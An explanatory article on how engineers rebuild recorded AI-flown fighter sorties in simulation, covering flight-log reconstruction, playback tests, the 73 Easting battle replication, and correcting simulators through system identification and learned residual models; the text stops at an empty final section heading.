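# Improving a military AI pilot by replaying recorded flights in simulation

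## What replaying a sortie means and why it is done

In December 2022 artificial intelligence flew a real fighter jet through mock air combat over California, a first for the United States Air Force. The software had learned to fight in a simulator, a computer model of the aircraft and its surroundings, where an AI pilot can fly millions of dogfights in a day. The dogfighting programme behind some of those first flights made only 21 real flights between December 2022 and September 2023, so engineers try to learn as much as they can from each one. They use the record of the flight to rebuild the engagement in the simulator, run it again with changes, retrain the software on the results and fly the new version.

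A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, from take-off to landing. The agent is the software that chooses the aircraft's manoeuvres, and its policy is the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, trained such a policy for a simulated fight of two F-16s against two. The policy takes the angles, distances and speed differences between the aircraft as input and outputs a heading and an airspeed, which the simulated jet holds for about five seconds. They used reinforcement learning, in which the agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. The reward rose when the agent's side pointed at the opposing aircraft while those aircraft pointed away, and rose further if the agent's side also had the speed to exploit the angle.

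### The loop in outline

The loop begins when the agent flies a sortie and onboard instruments record a flight log, a time-stamped record of the aircraft's motion, the commands, the sensor data and events such as a simulated missile launch. Engineers then rebuild the flight in the simulator, with the same starting positions and speeds and, as far as the log allows, the same weather and fuel load. They replay the log and compare the simulated flight with the real one. If the real aircraft came out of a hard turn 20 knots slower than the simulated one, the simulator is wrong about that turn, and the engineers use the flight data to correct it.

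Next the engineers vary the engagement. They might start the opponent two miles further back, or have it turn left instead of right, and the agent trains on each new version. Before the retrained agent goes back into the aircraft, the engineers test it in situations it has not trained on. The best test is a held-out flight, a real one that they kept out of both the correction and the training. Then the agent flies again, and the engineers use the new log to start another round.

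Replaying sorties is necessary because of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how an agent performs in the simulator and how it performs in the aircraft. When the gap is small, engineers say the agent has good sim-to-real transfer, meaning that its learned behaviour still works in the air. No air force has published a full account of this process for a combat aircraft. Official statements describe parts of it, and the technical detail comes mostly from published work on drones, robots and self-driving cars.

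### The aircraft behind most of the evidence

Most public evidence about AI fighter pilots comes from one jet, the X-62A VISTA, which the Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers modified this two-seat F-16 in the early 1990s to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023) describes most fully how it flies with an AI on board. A specially trained instructor sits in the back as the safety pilot and brings the jet to the right height and speed. The person in front loads an agent from a tablet, and a button in the cockpit gives the agent control. The safety pilot can take back control at any time. If the agent breaks one of the engineers' limits, the system disengages automatically and the jet returns to ordinary F-16 controls.

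The X-62A flies as a simulated F-16 even when the aircraft under test is an F-16, because individual jets differ slightly and the model removes that variation. Que Harris, a flight controls engineer at Lockheed Martin, explains in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that agents send commands to the jet as if to its simulated model. The X-62A's own software therefore helps make the aircraft behave like the simulator, which probably makes the step from simulator to air easier than it would be in an unmodified fighter.

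The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported that two programmes shared the jet for 12 flights in December 2022. Air Combat Evolution (ACE), run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, flew dogfights within visual range, where pilots can see each other. AFRL's own programme flew engagements beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors and missiles. Both programmes flew against computer-simulated opponents.

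A test that mixes real and simulated elements in this way is called live-virtual-constructive. It can combine real aircraft (live), people in simulators (virtual) and computer-generated forces (constructive), but need not include all three. Shield AI (2025), a maker of autonomy software, paired one real MQ-20 drone with a digital twin of the same aircraft. Some of these tests involve no AI pilot. *AETC links T-7A aircraft and simulators in first live-virtual flight test* (Singsit, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the Air Force had linked a T-7A training jet in flight with its ground-based simulators. When an AI agent flies a real aircraft against a simulated opponent, the log holds real data about the agent's aircraft, while the data about the opponent is simulator output even before the sortie is replayed.

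AI agents have now flown aircraft other than the X-62A. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the operational fleet. The aircraft is one of a group that the Air Force has fitted with a kit for switching between human and AI control. In November, Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that the Swedish manufacturer Saab had flown its own agents on a Gripen E in combat scenarios beyond visual range.

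### Three meanings of "replay"

Engineers use the word for three different procedures, and only two of them involve a recorded flight.

Playback runs an unchanged flight log through the simulator. To test the simulator, engineers place the simulated aircraft where the real one started, feed it the recorded commands and compare its path with the path in the log. Playback can't show what the agent would have done in another situation, because the agent makes no decisions during the run.

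Re-simulation also starts from the log, but the engineers change something, and the simulator must compute everything that follows. If the agent turns two seconds earlier, the recorded positions after that turn no longer apply to its aircraft. They may not apply to the opponent either, because a real pilot would have reacted to the new turn. Khatiri (2023) describes the same procedure for small drones, in which a tester reproduces a logged flight in simulation and then looks for similar scenarios where the drone might fail. Reproducing the original flight faithfully is itself a large problem, especially when the tester does not know the surroundings where the log was recorded.

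Terms for replay vary between industries. Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software to developers of self-driving vehicles, uses "log re-simulation" rather than "log replay" when a simulator controls the signal timing and the vehicle's dynamics. Identical inputs to a re-simulation always produce the same result, so an engineer who sees a different outcome knows that the change in the software or the scenario caused it. The company divides re-simulation into open-loop and closed-loop modes. Rerunning a dogfight with a retrained agent corresponds to the closed-loop mode, in which the software's new decisions move the simulated vehicle.

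Experience replay is part of the training algorithm and shares little with the other two kinds of replay beyond the name. Each time an agent acts, the algorithm can store a transition, made up of the situation *s*, the action *a*, the reward *r* and the next situation *s′*. Later it draws old transitions at random from the store and uses them to adjust the policy again. This step doesn't run a simulator, and the outcome can't change because *s′* is already recorded. The stored transitions usually come from simulation, so an agent can do a lot of experience replay without using data from a real flight. An agent can also learn to fight without experience replay. Of the four standard algorithms that Dantas and colleagues compared, two keep a store of this kind and two discard their data after each update. Proximal policy optimisation, which earned the highest reward, is one of the two that discard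 their data.

### Why live flight is scarce

Reinforcement learning depends on failure. Early in training, an agent repeatedly flies into the ground or its opponent, and it learns to stop because it is penalized for each crash. Nobody can allow such crashes in a crewed jet, so the agent has to be competent before it flies one.

Even then the flying is dangerous. In the dogfights of September 2023, the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The teams worked up to those passes in stages, beginning with defensive manoeuvres, and each stage required flights. Human pilots have accidents in this kind of training, and DARPA's video about the programme shows figures for mishaps and deaths in F-16 and F/A-18 dogfight practice between 2000 and 2016.

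Test flights are also limited by the supply of aircraft, crews and time on the test range. The X-62A can fly twice a day, and in late 2022 only three people were qualified to sit in its back seat. Breaking Defense also reported that the first AI flights slipped from 1 to 9 December 2022. The ACE programme had to fit its 21 flights into three test windows. The F-16s that have since joined the work should ease the shortage, but DARPA plans to fly several aircraft together in its next programme, which will use up sorties faster.

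Secrecy limits the data as well as the flying. Dantas and colleagues note that flight data for training agents are scarce, expensive to gather and, in defence, often classified, so one team may be unable to use data from another team's flights. Applied Intuition's *Securing Land, Air, Sea, and Space* points out that a simulator also lets a force try out new tactics and keep them hidden until it needs them in battle. The company sells simulators, but the point holds because anyone with a suitable sensor in reach can observe a manoeuvre over a test range.

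### What a real flight supplies

If a simulator's builders left out a delay between command and response, or got the drag in a hard turn slightly wrong, even a billion simulated fights will repeat the mistake, and the agent will learn to rely on it. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said in 2024 that until an agent actually flies, "It's all guesswork". A real flight can expose this kind of mistake in seconds.

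The first flights mildly supported his view. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the team met no major issues but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not say what the differences were or how large, which outsiders would need to know to judge the method.

What developers can learn from a flight also depends on which parts of it are real. The December 2022 sorties had simulated adversaries and weapons, so developers could use the logs to correct a model of the aircraft, but not to learn how a missile or an enemy pilot behaves. Later tests have replaced some of the simulated parts with real ones. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes eight flights on which an agent made 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet,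 using data from an infrared sensor on the X-62A instead of simulated target data. Developers can use the logs of those flights to find errors in a simulated sensor, which they could not do with the earlier logs.

### What the programmes have disclosed

The clearest public statement that flight data return to the simulator comes from Tara Copp of the Associated Press, who watched the X-62A fly with the Air Force Secretary on board in May 2024. In her story, carried by KSL as *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*, she reports that the software first learns in a simulator and then tests its conclusions in flight, and that the performance data go back into the simulator for the AI to learn more. She does not explain the central step, which is how engineers use the data. They could be correcting the model of the aircraft, restaging particular engagements, or both.

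An official quoted by AFRL in 2023 said that flight data was used to improve the algorithms and the vehicle models, which covers both retraining and correcting the simulator. Another official said that the team could update its agents from flight data and fly the new ones within hours. ACE reprogrammed its agents almost daily during its test windows and changed more than 100,000 lines of software over the 21 flights. The team fixed its software quickly, but these figures do not show how much of that work came from rerunning recorded fights, since a programmer can also fix a fault after reading the log.

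The source that comes closest to describing replay itself is Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), about a missile-evasion project called Have Remy. The company writes that its engineers recreated the agent's real-world behaviour in simulation, then developed and tested updates in hours, a cycle it calls "fly-fix-fly". The Aviationist (2026) could not tell from the company's release whether the team had repeated this cycle or gone from training to flight only once. A later trade report, Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, supports a repeated cycle, though it too relies on the company's word, given in a briefing. It says that after each batch of flights the team updated the software almost overnight and flew again the next day.

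None of these accounts includes the number of times engineers rerun a single sortie, and neither the Air Force nor DARPA appears to have published a figure. Claims about replaying a flight "thousands of times" describe what simulation allows. Lockheed Martin's "billions of simulated missions" and the millions of dogfights a day in Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* are totals for general training, in which agents fight invented engagements rather than replay recorded flights.

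Rerunning a sortie thousands of times would be feasible. At a million simulated dogfights a day, a thousand take about a minute and a half, though a detailed reconstruction of a real flight would probably run more slowly than a training fight. But a thousand reruns of one sortie provide less information about the aircraft than a thousand real flights would. The only real-world data comes from the one flight log. The simulator generates the rest, so the reruns also reflect any simulator errors the engineers have not yet found.

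## Rebuilding a recorded flight in the simulator

Engineers decide before take-off what to record, and that decision limits what a replay can show, because a rebuilt flight can be no more accurate than its log. Lockheed Martin describes recreating an agent's in-flight behaviour but gives no procedure. Flight-test engineers and developers of self-driving cars have published methods for most of the steps.

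### What the flight log holds

Mock air combat was first recorded on instrumented ranges. Paul Averna, an executive at Cubic Defense, which makes the equipment, writes that the first system dates from 1972, after the US Air Force had struggled in combat over Vietnam. *U.S. Navy/USAF Development of Tactical Aircrew Combat Training System* (1980) reports that four such ranges were operating in the United States and one in Sardinia.

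*A Comparative Analysis of Internal and External Solutions* (Panarisi, 2001) describes how aircrews without instrumented ranges sketched their turns on paper in the cockpit and redrew them on a whiteboard after landing. On instrumented ranges, aircraft carried a pod in place of a weapon. The pod measured airspeed, acceleration and attitude (the direction of the nose and the tilt of the wings) and sent the readings to the ground. Towers fixed the aircraft's position from the direction of the pod's radio signal or the time it took to arrive. More advanced systems also recorded each weapon release, and a computer calculated where the missile would have flown and how likely it was to kill. Crews could then watch the fight from any angle. The display only drew the recorded positions, so it needed no model of how the aircraft flies.

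An AI agent's log must include all of this, along with what the agent received and what it decided. A command passes through several stages before it moves the control surfaces. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), about software that kept the X-62A inside safety limits in September 2024, describes a module that sends the aircraft's state to such software and converts the pitch and roll rates the software returns into actuator commands. If the log holds only the requested rates, engineers can't tell a slow actuator from an error in the aerodynamic model.

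The agent's inputs also need a separate record, exactly as the agent received them, because the agent acts on an estimate of the opponent's position that may be late or wrong. This estimate is usually a sensor track, a running estimate of another aircraft's position and velocity built from successive detections.

Engineers can estimate the wind by subtracting the aircraft's velocity through the air from its velocity over the ground. They also need to know how much fuel the jet had, because a lighter jet turns harder for the same lift. For a simulated missile, the log should include the launch time, the target and the version of the missile model, since a later version may score the same shot differently.

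### Turning the records into one flight

Instruments record at different rates and at slightly different moments. *AWEsome* (2017), a paper on a small aircraft for wind-energy research, used an autopilot that stored position and attitude more often than airspeed, and paired each airspeed reading with the last position reading before it. This method is simple, but if position is recorded ten times a second, the paired readings can be up to 0.1 seconds apart, and a jet at 250 metres per second covers 25 metres in that time. Interpolating between the position readings on either side removes most of the error.

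Each aircraft also has its own clock. If both recorders stamp their data with GPS time, the logs line up directly. Otherwise, engineers have to align them using an event that both recorded, such as a radio call. Panarisi found that synchronising tapes from several cockpits was difficult and slow.

Even with the clocks aligned, the instruments' readings are inconsistent. *Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation* (2017) explains that sensors have biases and noise, so the recorded velocity may not match the velocity engineers get by adding up the recorded accelerations. Small biases matter because the errors they cause grow over time. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 g too high (g is the acceleration of gravity), the calculated position is off by about 20 metres after 20 seconds and more than four kilometres after five minutes.

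Flight-path reconstruction is the standard remedy. *A Two-Stage Batch Algorithm for Nonlinear Static Parameter Estimation* (2020) describes a typical version. Engineers use the measured accelerations and rotation rates in the equations of motion to calculate the aircraft's velocity and attitude over time. They compare the results with separate measurements of airspeed, airflow angles and attitude. Then they solve for the instrument errors that would explain the differences, commonly by treating each reading as (1 + λ) × true value + *b*, where λ is a scale error and *b* a constant bias. Because the flight is over, they can use readings from both before and after a given moment, which the aircraft's own computer could not do in the air.

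Smoothing too heavily erases real events such as a gust or a sharp pull on the controls, and no amount of smoothing can recover detail that the recorder never stored. *A Constant-Gain Equation-Error Framework for Airliner Aerodynamic Monitoring Using QAR Data* (2025) uses airliner data in which forward acceleration is stored in steps of 0.0039 g. The average error left after the researchers fitted their model was about that size, so a better model might not have improved the match. The agent's recorded inputs should stay unsmoothed because the agent acted on the noisy values.

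### Recovering the opponent's path

If the opponent was a real aircraft with its own recorder, engineers process its log in the same way and align both logs to one clock. Without that log, they calculate the opponent's position at each moment from the position and attitude of the agent's aircraft and the direction and distance its sensors measured. Any error in the position or attitude of the agent's aircraft carries over to the opponent's calculated position. At a distance of ten kilometres, a one-degree error in direction shifts that position by about 175 metres.

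Reconstructing a flight from camera footage is harder because a camera measures direction but not distance. *Reconstruction of Potential Flight Paths for the January 2015 Gimbal UAP* (2023) uses 34 seconds of video from the targeting pod of a US Navy F/A-18F to reconstruct potential paths of an unidentified object. The first step was to reconstruct the fighter's own path, and the result depended heavily on the wind, which weather records suggested was about 120 knots. Even when the fighter's path is known, the object's path remains uncertain because a nearby object and a faster, more distant one can produce the same sequence of directions.

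Tracks also break off because the fighter radars that Panarisi describes cover only a fairly small cone ahead of the aircraft, so an opponent that slips behind disappears from the record. Engineers can draw a plausible curve across the gap, but even if the simulator reproduces that curve perfectly, they still won't know where the opponent really went.

### Playing back the commands

Command playback is the plain log playback introduced earlier. The agent plays no part in it, so any difference between the recorded and simulated flights comes from the aircraft model, the reconstructed conditions or the log.

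An invented example shows how they can tell these apart. Suppose the real jet holds a level turn at 250 metres per second and 6 g. Its turn rate in radians per second is

*g*√(*n*² − 1) / *V*

where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared, *n* is the load on the aircraft in multiples of its weight, and *V* is its speed. With *n* at 6, the jet turns at 13.3 degrees a second. Given the same commands, the simulated jet pulls 6.3 g and turns at 14.0 degrees a second. An error of 5 per cent in the load looks harmless, but after 20 seconds the headings differ by about 14 degrees and the two aircraft are some 300 metres apart. In a gun fight, that could decide which aircraft has the other in its sights.

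Now suppose both jets turn at 14.0 degrees a second, but the real one responds 0.2 seconds later because the simulator's builders left out a delay. The heading error grows to about 2.8 degrees as the turn begins and stays there. When the commands end the turn, the real jet also stops turning 0.2 seconds late, so it catches up and the heading error disappears, whereas the 14-degree error from the wrong turn rate would remain.

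| Difference between simulator and log | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Heading error grows throughout a turn | Wrong lift, weight or control response |
| Heading error is steady in the turn and disappears afterwards | Missing delay, or misaligned clocks |
| Position drifts although heading and airspeed match | Wrong wind |
| Speed error grows in hard turns but not in level flight | Wrong drag |
| Errors come and go without relation to the commands | Turbulence or sensor noise |

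These patterns are only clues, because different errors can produce the same one. For example, a missing delay and a clock error of 0.2 seconds look the same in a single turn. Engineers can tell them apart by looking for a bump of turbulence that affected several instruments at once. If the bump appears at different times in different records, the clocks are wrong.

Long playbacks are hard to interpret because an early error changes everything after it. *System Identification of a Rigid Wing Airborne Wind Energy System* (2017) tested a model of a small aircraft on a recorded flight that had not been used to build the model. According to the study, a small uncertainty about how quickly the aircraft's pitching motion dies away can make the predicted pitch angle inaccurate as errors add up. Turbulence also leaves patterns in the error that even a correct model would not remove. The study measured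 the match with Theil's inequality coefficient, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a model that explains none of the data, and counted 0.25 or less as accurate. A single score for the whole flight can hide a brief failure in the hardest turn, so engineers also restart the playback every few seconds from the recorded state and compare the short stretches. They can then fit a correction for any fault they find in the model.

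### Giving the agent control again

Command playback tests the aircraft model but not the agent, its sensors or the software that connects them. In agent playback, engineers keep the recorded situation unchanged and let the same version of the agent fly from the recorded start. If the whole system is accurate, the agent should make roughly the same decisions as it did in the air.

A simpler check should come first. *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022) describes how Waymo, the self-driving car company, tests its software at a single moment in a log, without letting the simulation move forward. For an aircraft, engineers would give the agent the inputs it received at that moment and compare its command with the recorded one. If the commands differ, the simulator's flight model can't be the cause, because it has not run. The engineers may have loaded the wrong version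 of the agent, or the log may lack something the agent used.

Waymo's other method starts at a chosen moment in the log and continues with simulated data, as agent playback does. As the simulated aircraft moves, the simulator generates sensor readings from its new position, and the agent responds to them. The opponent can follow its recorded path. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, replays other vehicles this way and lists their failure to react as a weakness. The comparison is therefore valid only while the agent stays close to its recorded flight. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced another driving benchmark, warns that such a run "quickly diverges" from the log once the software chooses different actions.

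If command playback matches the log but agent playback does not, the fault probably lies in what the agent senses or in the timing of its decisions. Driving research shows how easily engineers can blame the wrong part. In *RECAST* (2026), the same driving software got different safety results depending on how the simulator drew the other vehicles. *AETHER* (2026) found that log-replay tests systematically counted collisions caused by the simulation as failures of the driving software. Neither study involved aircraft, but a badly drawn jet could similarly mislead an agent that uses an infrared camera.

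Agent playback can also match the log when the aircraft model is wrong. In the turning example, an agent trying to keep its nose on the opponent would ease off if the simulated jet turned too fast. Its heading could then match the log, and the error would show only in its commands. Command playback is therefore still needed even when agent playback matches the log.

### Timing and random seeds

Agent playback can also fail if the agent makes its decisions at slightly different moments in the replay than in the recorded flight. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes a simulator for combat beyond visual range in which the agent decides every 0.4 seconds, while the flight model in the faster of its two versions advances in steps of 0.02 seconds or less. If a replay of such an agent began halfway between two recorded decisions, each command would come 0.2 seconds early or late. At 14.0 degrees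 a second, this produces the same 2.8-degree error as the missing delay, and engineers might change a correct aircraft model to remove it. Processing time on the real aircraft can also shift the timing of commands, so it helps to run the agent on the flight computer, connected to the simulator. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, reports that the X-62A teams already used this kind of hardware-in-the-loop setup before live flight.

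Many agents and simulators also use random numbers. A policy may choose between manoeuvres at random, and the simulator may add random noise to a sensor or decide by chance whether a missile hits. The numbers come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. To repeat a run exactly, engineers have to save the seed and keep the software unchanged. Sun and Tan's simulator has a slower and a faster version, and they do not present the two as numerically identical. When an agent's choice is close, a tiny difference in a calculated angle is enough to make it break left instead of right, and after that the two fights have little in common.

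A random seed can't reproduce the gusts and sensor noise of the real flight. Engineers can feed in the disturbances the log captured, but to account for the rest they have to run the playback with many seeds and check whether the real flight falls within the spread of results. If the agent broke left in the real flight and does so in 40 of 100 simulated runs, that one flight is no reason to think the simulator is wrong.

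### The tank battle that analysts fought again

The best-documented attempt to rebuild a real fight and then change it involved tanks. On 26 February 1991, three troops of US cavalry destroyed a larger Iraqi force near a map line called 73 Easting and lost only two vehicles, one to friendly fire. *73 Easting* (1992), edited by Orlansky and Thorpe, describes how a DARPA-funded team reconstructed the battle. The team walked the battlefield, interviewed the soldiers and collected radio recordings. They used this evidence to set each vehicle's position every few minutes, and software moved the vehicles between those positions. When the soldiers' accounts conflicted, the team had them watch the simulation together and work out what had happened.

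To reproduce the battle exactly, the programmers had to override the simulated crews' decisions so that each vehicle reached its place on time and hit the same target as in the real battle. This meant the reconstruction could not be used to study what would have happened if something had changed. Andrew Ceranowicz, who built it, explained that the crews would need more general orders before they could respond to a changed battle. The Iraqi side was harder still, because the team had no simulated forces that fought as Iraqis did, and Thorpe told the conference, "We don't know what was in their mind".

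*73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle, 1992) describes another reconstruction of the battle, in Janus, a US Army combat model in which the crews' shots could miss. Average vehicle losses over three runs were close to the real ones, even though the simulated tanks fired 477 rounds and the real ones had fired 125. Christenson and Zirkle attributed the extra rounds largely to missing data on the real ammunition, which made the simulated guns less deadly, and to simulated tanks shooting at empty positions.

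They then changed the conditions. The real battle took place in a sandstorm, and only the Americans had thermal sights that could see through it. In clear weather, with both sides' tactics unchanged, the simulated losses were nearly equal. When the storm remained but both sides had thermal sights, the Americans lost almost two vehicles for every Iraqi one. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) reports further runs that corrected the Iraqis' poorly dug positions and their failure to warn of the attack. Correcting both mistakes raised American losses from two vehicles to almost 50, while correcting only one left them at five or fewer. Biddle concluded that American technology had been so effective because Iraqi mistakes gave it openings, a result that would have been hard to find without rerunning the battle. However, Christenson and Zirkle's report indicates that Biddle's early work started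 from their version of the simulation, so that version's gunnery problems may have carried over into his.

A later reconstruction shows how much freedom analysts have to make a model match history. In *Recreating the Battle of 73 Easting in a Constructive Combat Model*, Daniels and Petty (2012) set out to adjust a commercial simulator until it reproduced the battle's historical outcome. With the vehicles, weapons and weather entered, it still produced far too many American losses, so they cut the chance of a hit to a quarter of its original value for one Iraqi gun and to a tenth for another. Poor Iraqi training might justify some reduction, but the outcome of one battle can't show whether these values were right or the error was elsewhere in the model. An aircraft's log allows a stricter test of a simulated turn, because it records heading, speed and load many times a second. But the result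 of a single missile shot gives engineers almost as little to check the model against as the battle's outcome did.

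## Correcting the simulator with flight data

When playback shows the simulated jet turning faster than the real one, engineers can correct the simulator in two ways. System identification keeps the simulator's equations and adjusts physical quantities such as lift, drag or a control delay until the predictions fit the flight log. A residual model leaves those quantities unchanged and adds a correction, learned from flight data, to the simulator's predictions. Engineers can also combine the two methods, and the documented cases involve drones and walking robots.

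### Adjusting the physical parameters

System identification is a search for the parameter values with which the simulator best reproduces the log. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, write the basic problem as

θ* = arg min Σₜ ‖*x*ₜ₊₁ − *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ; θ)‖²

Here *x*ₜ is the recorded state of the machine at time step *t*, *u*ₜ is the recorded command at that step, and *x*ₜ₊₁ is the recorded state one step later. For an aircraft, the state would include position, velocity and attitude. The function *f* is the simulator, and θ is the list of parameters the engineers may adjust. The double bars give the size of the gap between the recorded state and the predicted one. Squaring the gap makes large errors count for more, and Σₜ adds up the squares over the whole log. "Arg min" picks out θ*,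 the value of θ that makes this total smallest.

If a multiplier on lift were the only adjustable parameter, fitting it to the turning jet would take one division. The real jet pulled 6 g and the simulated one 6.3 g, so the multiplier would be 6 divided by 6.3, or about 0.95.

Real fits involve many parameters and longer stretches of motion. Sobanbabu and colleagues cut their logs into clips and ran a command playback of each one. They weighted the errors, since metres and degrees can't be added together directly, and penalised parameter values far from the starting estimate. A search program then drew a batch of candidate values, simulated them all in parallel and drew the next batch closer to the ones that fitted best. Very short clips missed effects that build up slowly, and the simulated robot became unstable in long ones. A random mix of lengths between 0.05 and 2 seconds worked better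 than any fixed length.

Because the parameters have a physical meaning, a correct value should also hold in manoeuvres that the log doesn't contain. But system identification can only correct parameters that are already in the equations. If the equations leave out a control delay, adjusting lift and drag won't add one, and the search may distort both to reproduce the delay's effects.

### Faults that look alike

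The extra 0.3 g could come from an error in the simulated jet's lift, its weight or its flight-control system. The load on an aircraft is its lift divided by its weight, so a simulated jet that is about 5 per cent too light, perhaps because someone entered the wrong fuel load, would show the same error as one with too much lift. The simulated flight-control system might also raise the nose too far in response to the same pull on the stick. Engineers can check for this last error if the log includes the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If both jets flew the turn at the same angle, the fault is in the lift or the weight.

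A full-throttle acceleration in level flight can separate an error in mass from an error in lift. More turns, hard or gentle, won't separate them, and neither will steady level flight, because both depend on the ratio of lift to mass. Suppose the real jet gains 4 metres per second of speed every second. A simulated jet that is 5 per cent too light gains about 4.2, so after ten seconds it is some 2 metres per second faster than the real one. An error in lift would hardly change the acceleration, because the jet can fly at a slightly different angle to get the lift it needs to carry its weight. An error in engine thrust could produce the same 2 metres per second difference, so it would be wise to weigh the jet as well.

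If the simulated jet turned too quickly because it was too light, and the engineers reduced its lift instead of correcting its weight, the turn would match the log. But the agent would go on training in an aircraft that accelerates too quickly out of every turn, and when someone entered the correct fuel load for the next sortie, the simulated jet would turn too slowly.

A delay can also be mistaken for a sluggish response. In the earlier example, a response that started 0.2 seconds late put the heading 2.8 degrees behind. A response that starts at once but builds up gradually, with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, also ends up 2.8 degrees behind. To tell them apart, the pilot can push and pull the stick in a steady rhythm, one cycle every two seconds. A pure delay only makes the jet's swings later, while a sluggish response also makes them about 15 per cent smaller.

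Sobanbabu and colleagues chose such manoeuvres by calculating Fisher information, which measures how strongly the recorded motion would change if a parameter changed slightly. The more information a motion carries about a parameter, the more precisely that parameter can be estimated. In the turning example, a little more lift and a little less weight alter the path identically, so the calculation would show that turns alone cannot distinguish the two changes.

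The researchers tested the method on a four-legged robot carrying a 4.7-kilogram load. A first fit, from hand-designed motions, barely helped the robot tilt its body to commanded angles. The error was 96 per cent of its value with the uncorrected simulator, probably because those motions had hardly exercised the parameters that govern tilting. After the robot performed the calculated motions, the error fell to 73 per cent. In a forward jump, the error fell from 60 to 48 per cent of the uncorrected value. For an aircraft, such a calculation would produce a list of test points (planned manoeuvres for the next flight), and a pilot would still have to judge whether each was safe to fly.

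### Adding a learned correction

Some effects are hard to write as an equation with a few adjustable numbers. A residual model handles them by learning the simulator's error directly:

next state = simulator prediction + learned correction

To fit the correction, engineers go through the log step by step and subtract the simulator's prediction from what really happened. They then train a model, often a neural network, to predict the difference. *RACER* (2026), about a racing robot with wheels on its legs, uses this form. In the symbols of the previous formula, the quantity to make small is

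*L*(φ) = (1/*N*) Σₜ ‖*x*ₜ₊₁ − *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ) − *d*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ; φ)‖²

where *d* is the learned correction, φ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, *N* is the number of recorded steps and *L* is the average squared error that remains after the correction. The simulator *f* no longer has a θ because its parameters stay fixed.

*Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to predict the part of a drone's acceleration that the simulator missed. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared predicted and recorded states one step later, because measured accelerations were too noisy. Both papers also penalised networks whose output changes sharply after a small change in input, since such a network has probably fitted noise.

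Engineers can also correct the simulator's input. *World Translation* (2026) distinguishes residual dynamics, which change the simulator's output, from residual actions, which change the command so that the simulator produces a more realistic result. If the real jet turns less sharply than the simulated one, a residual action reduces each pull on the stick before it reaches the simulated aircraft. The motion then stays within the simulator's physics, but a residual action can't reproduce an effect that no command could cause, such as a sideways gust.

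*World Translation* also points out that both kinds assume anything important the sensors don't measure can be worked out from recent observations. For example, a correction that receives only the jet's motion and commands has no input for the fuel load. If it was trained on a flight with nearly empty tanks, it will treat a fully fuelled jet as if it were light, unless its inputs include enough recent motion to reveal the difference.

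A residual model's main weakness is that it is flexible enough to absorb any error in the data. If the wind estimate is wrong or a clock is misaligned, the model fits the resulting error as if it were aerodynamics. *QuadVerse* (2026) recorded about ten minutes of a four-legged robot walking over rough ground. It corrected the simulated terrain before fitting a correction to the robot's joint commands, so that errors from badly modelled ground would not end up in the motor correction. The equivalent for a jet would be to correct the wind and weight estimates and align the clocks before fitting the residual.

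Retraining a large network on a short log can also erase what it learned earlier from much more data. *RACER* first trained its correction in simulation and then froze that network, so the real data could change only a small added part.

### Where a correction stops being valid

A correction fitted in one part of the flight envelope (the range of speeds, heights and loads at which an aircraft can fly) can make the simulator less accurate in another. Suppose the simulator's lift is 5 per cent too high everywhere, but the only log comes from the 6 g turn. A residual model could match that log by subtracting a constant 0.3 g. In a gentle turn where the real jet pulls 2 g, the uncorrected simulator gives 2.1 g and the corrected one gives 1.8 g, which is twice as far from the real value.

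In that example a better formula would have avoided the problem, because the true error is proportional to the load. In real flight the error may not follow such a simple rule. At a high angle of attack the air stops following the wing smoothly, and close to the speed of sound drag rises steeply, so the simulator's error in a moderate turn at medium speed is a poor guide to its error in those conditions. Ren and colleagues list this as a limitation of their system. Their drone gathered data while flying stably, so the correction was based on little data from near the limits of what the drone could do.

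Engineers can try to find out where a correction is a guess. One common method is to use an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where the log contains plenty of similar moments, but elsewhere they can disagree because the data doesn't constrain them. For example, three networks might all subtract 0.3 g in the 6 g turn, but give corrections of −0.3, −0.1 and +0.1 g in a slow climbing turn that the log lacks. The average is of little use there, but the spread shows that the correction is uncertain. Engineers could then fly a test point in that region, or train the agent on the whole range of corrections, a form of domain randomisation. Pan and colleagues used an ensemble of three networks but took only the average, to steady a correction learned from a few seconds of flight.

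A Gaussian process gives a similar warning. This statistical model predicts a range of values instead of a single one, and the range widens as the situation becomes less like the recorded data.

Neither method detects an error that runs through all the data. If the clocks were misaligned, every network in the ensemble would learn the same false delay, and their predictions would agree closely. Engineers also need to separate uncertainty from limited data from real randomness. More flights will reduce the uncertainty about lift at a given speed, but they won't make turbulence predictable.

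### DARPA's programme for better combat models

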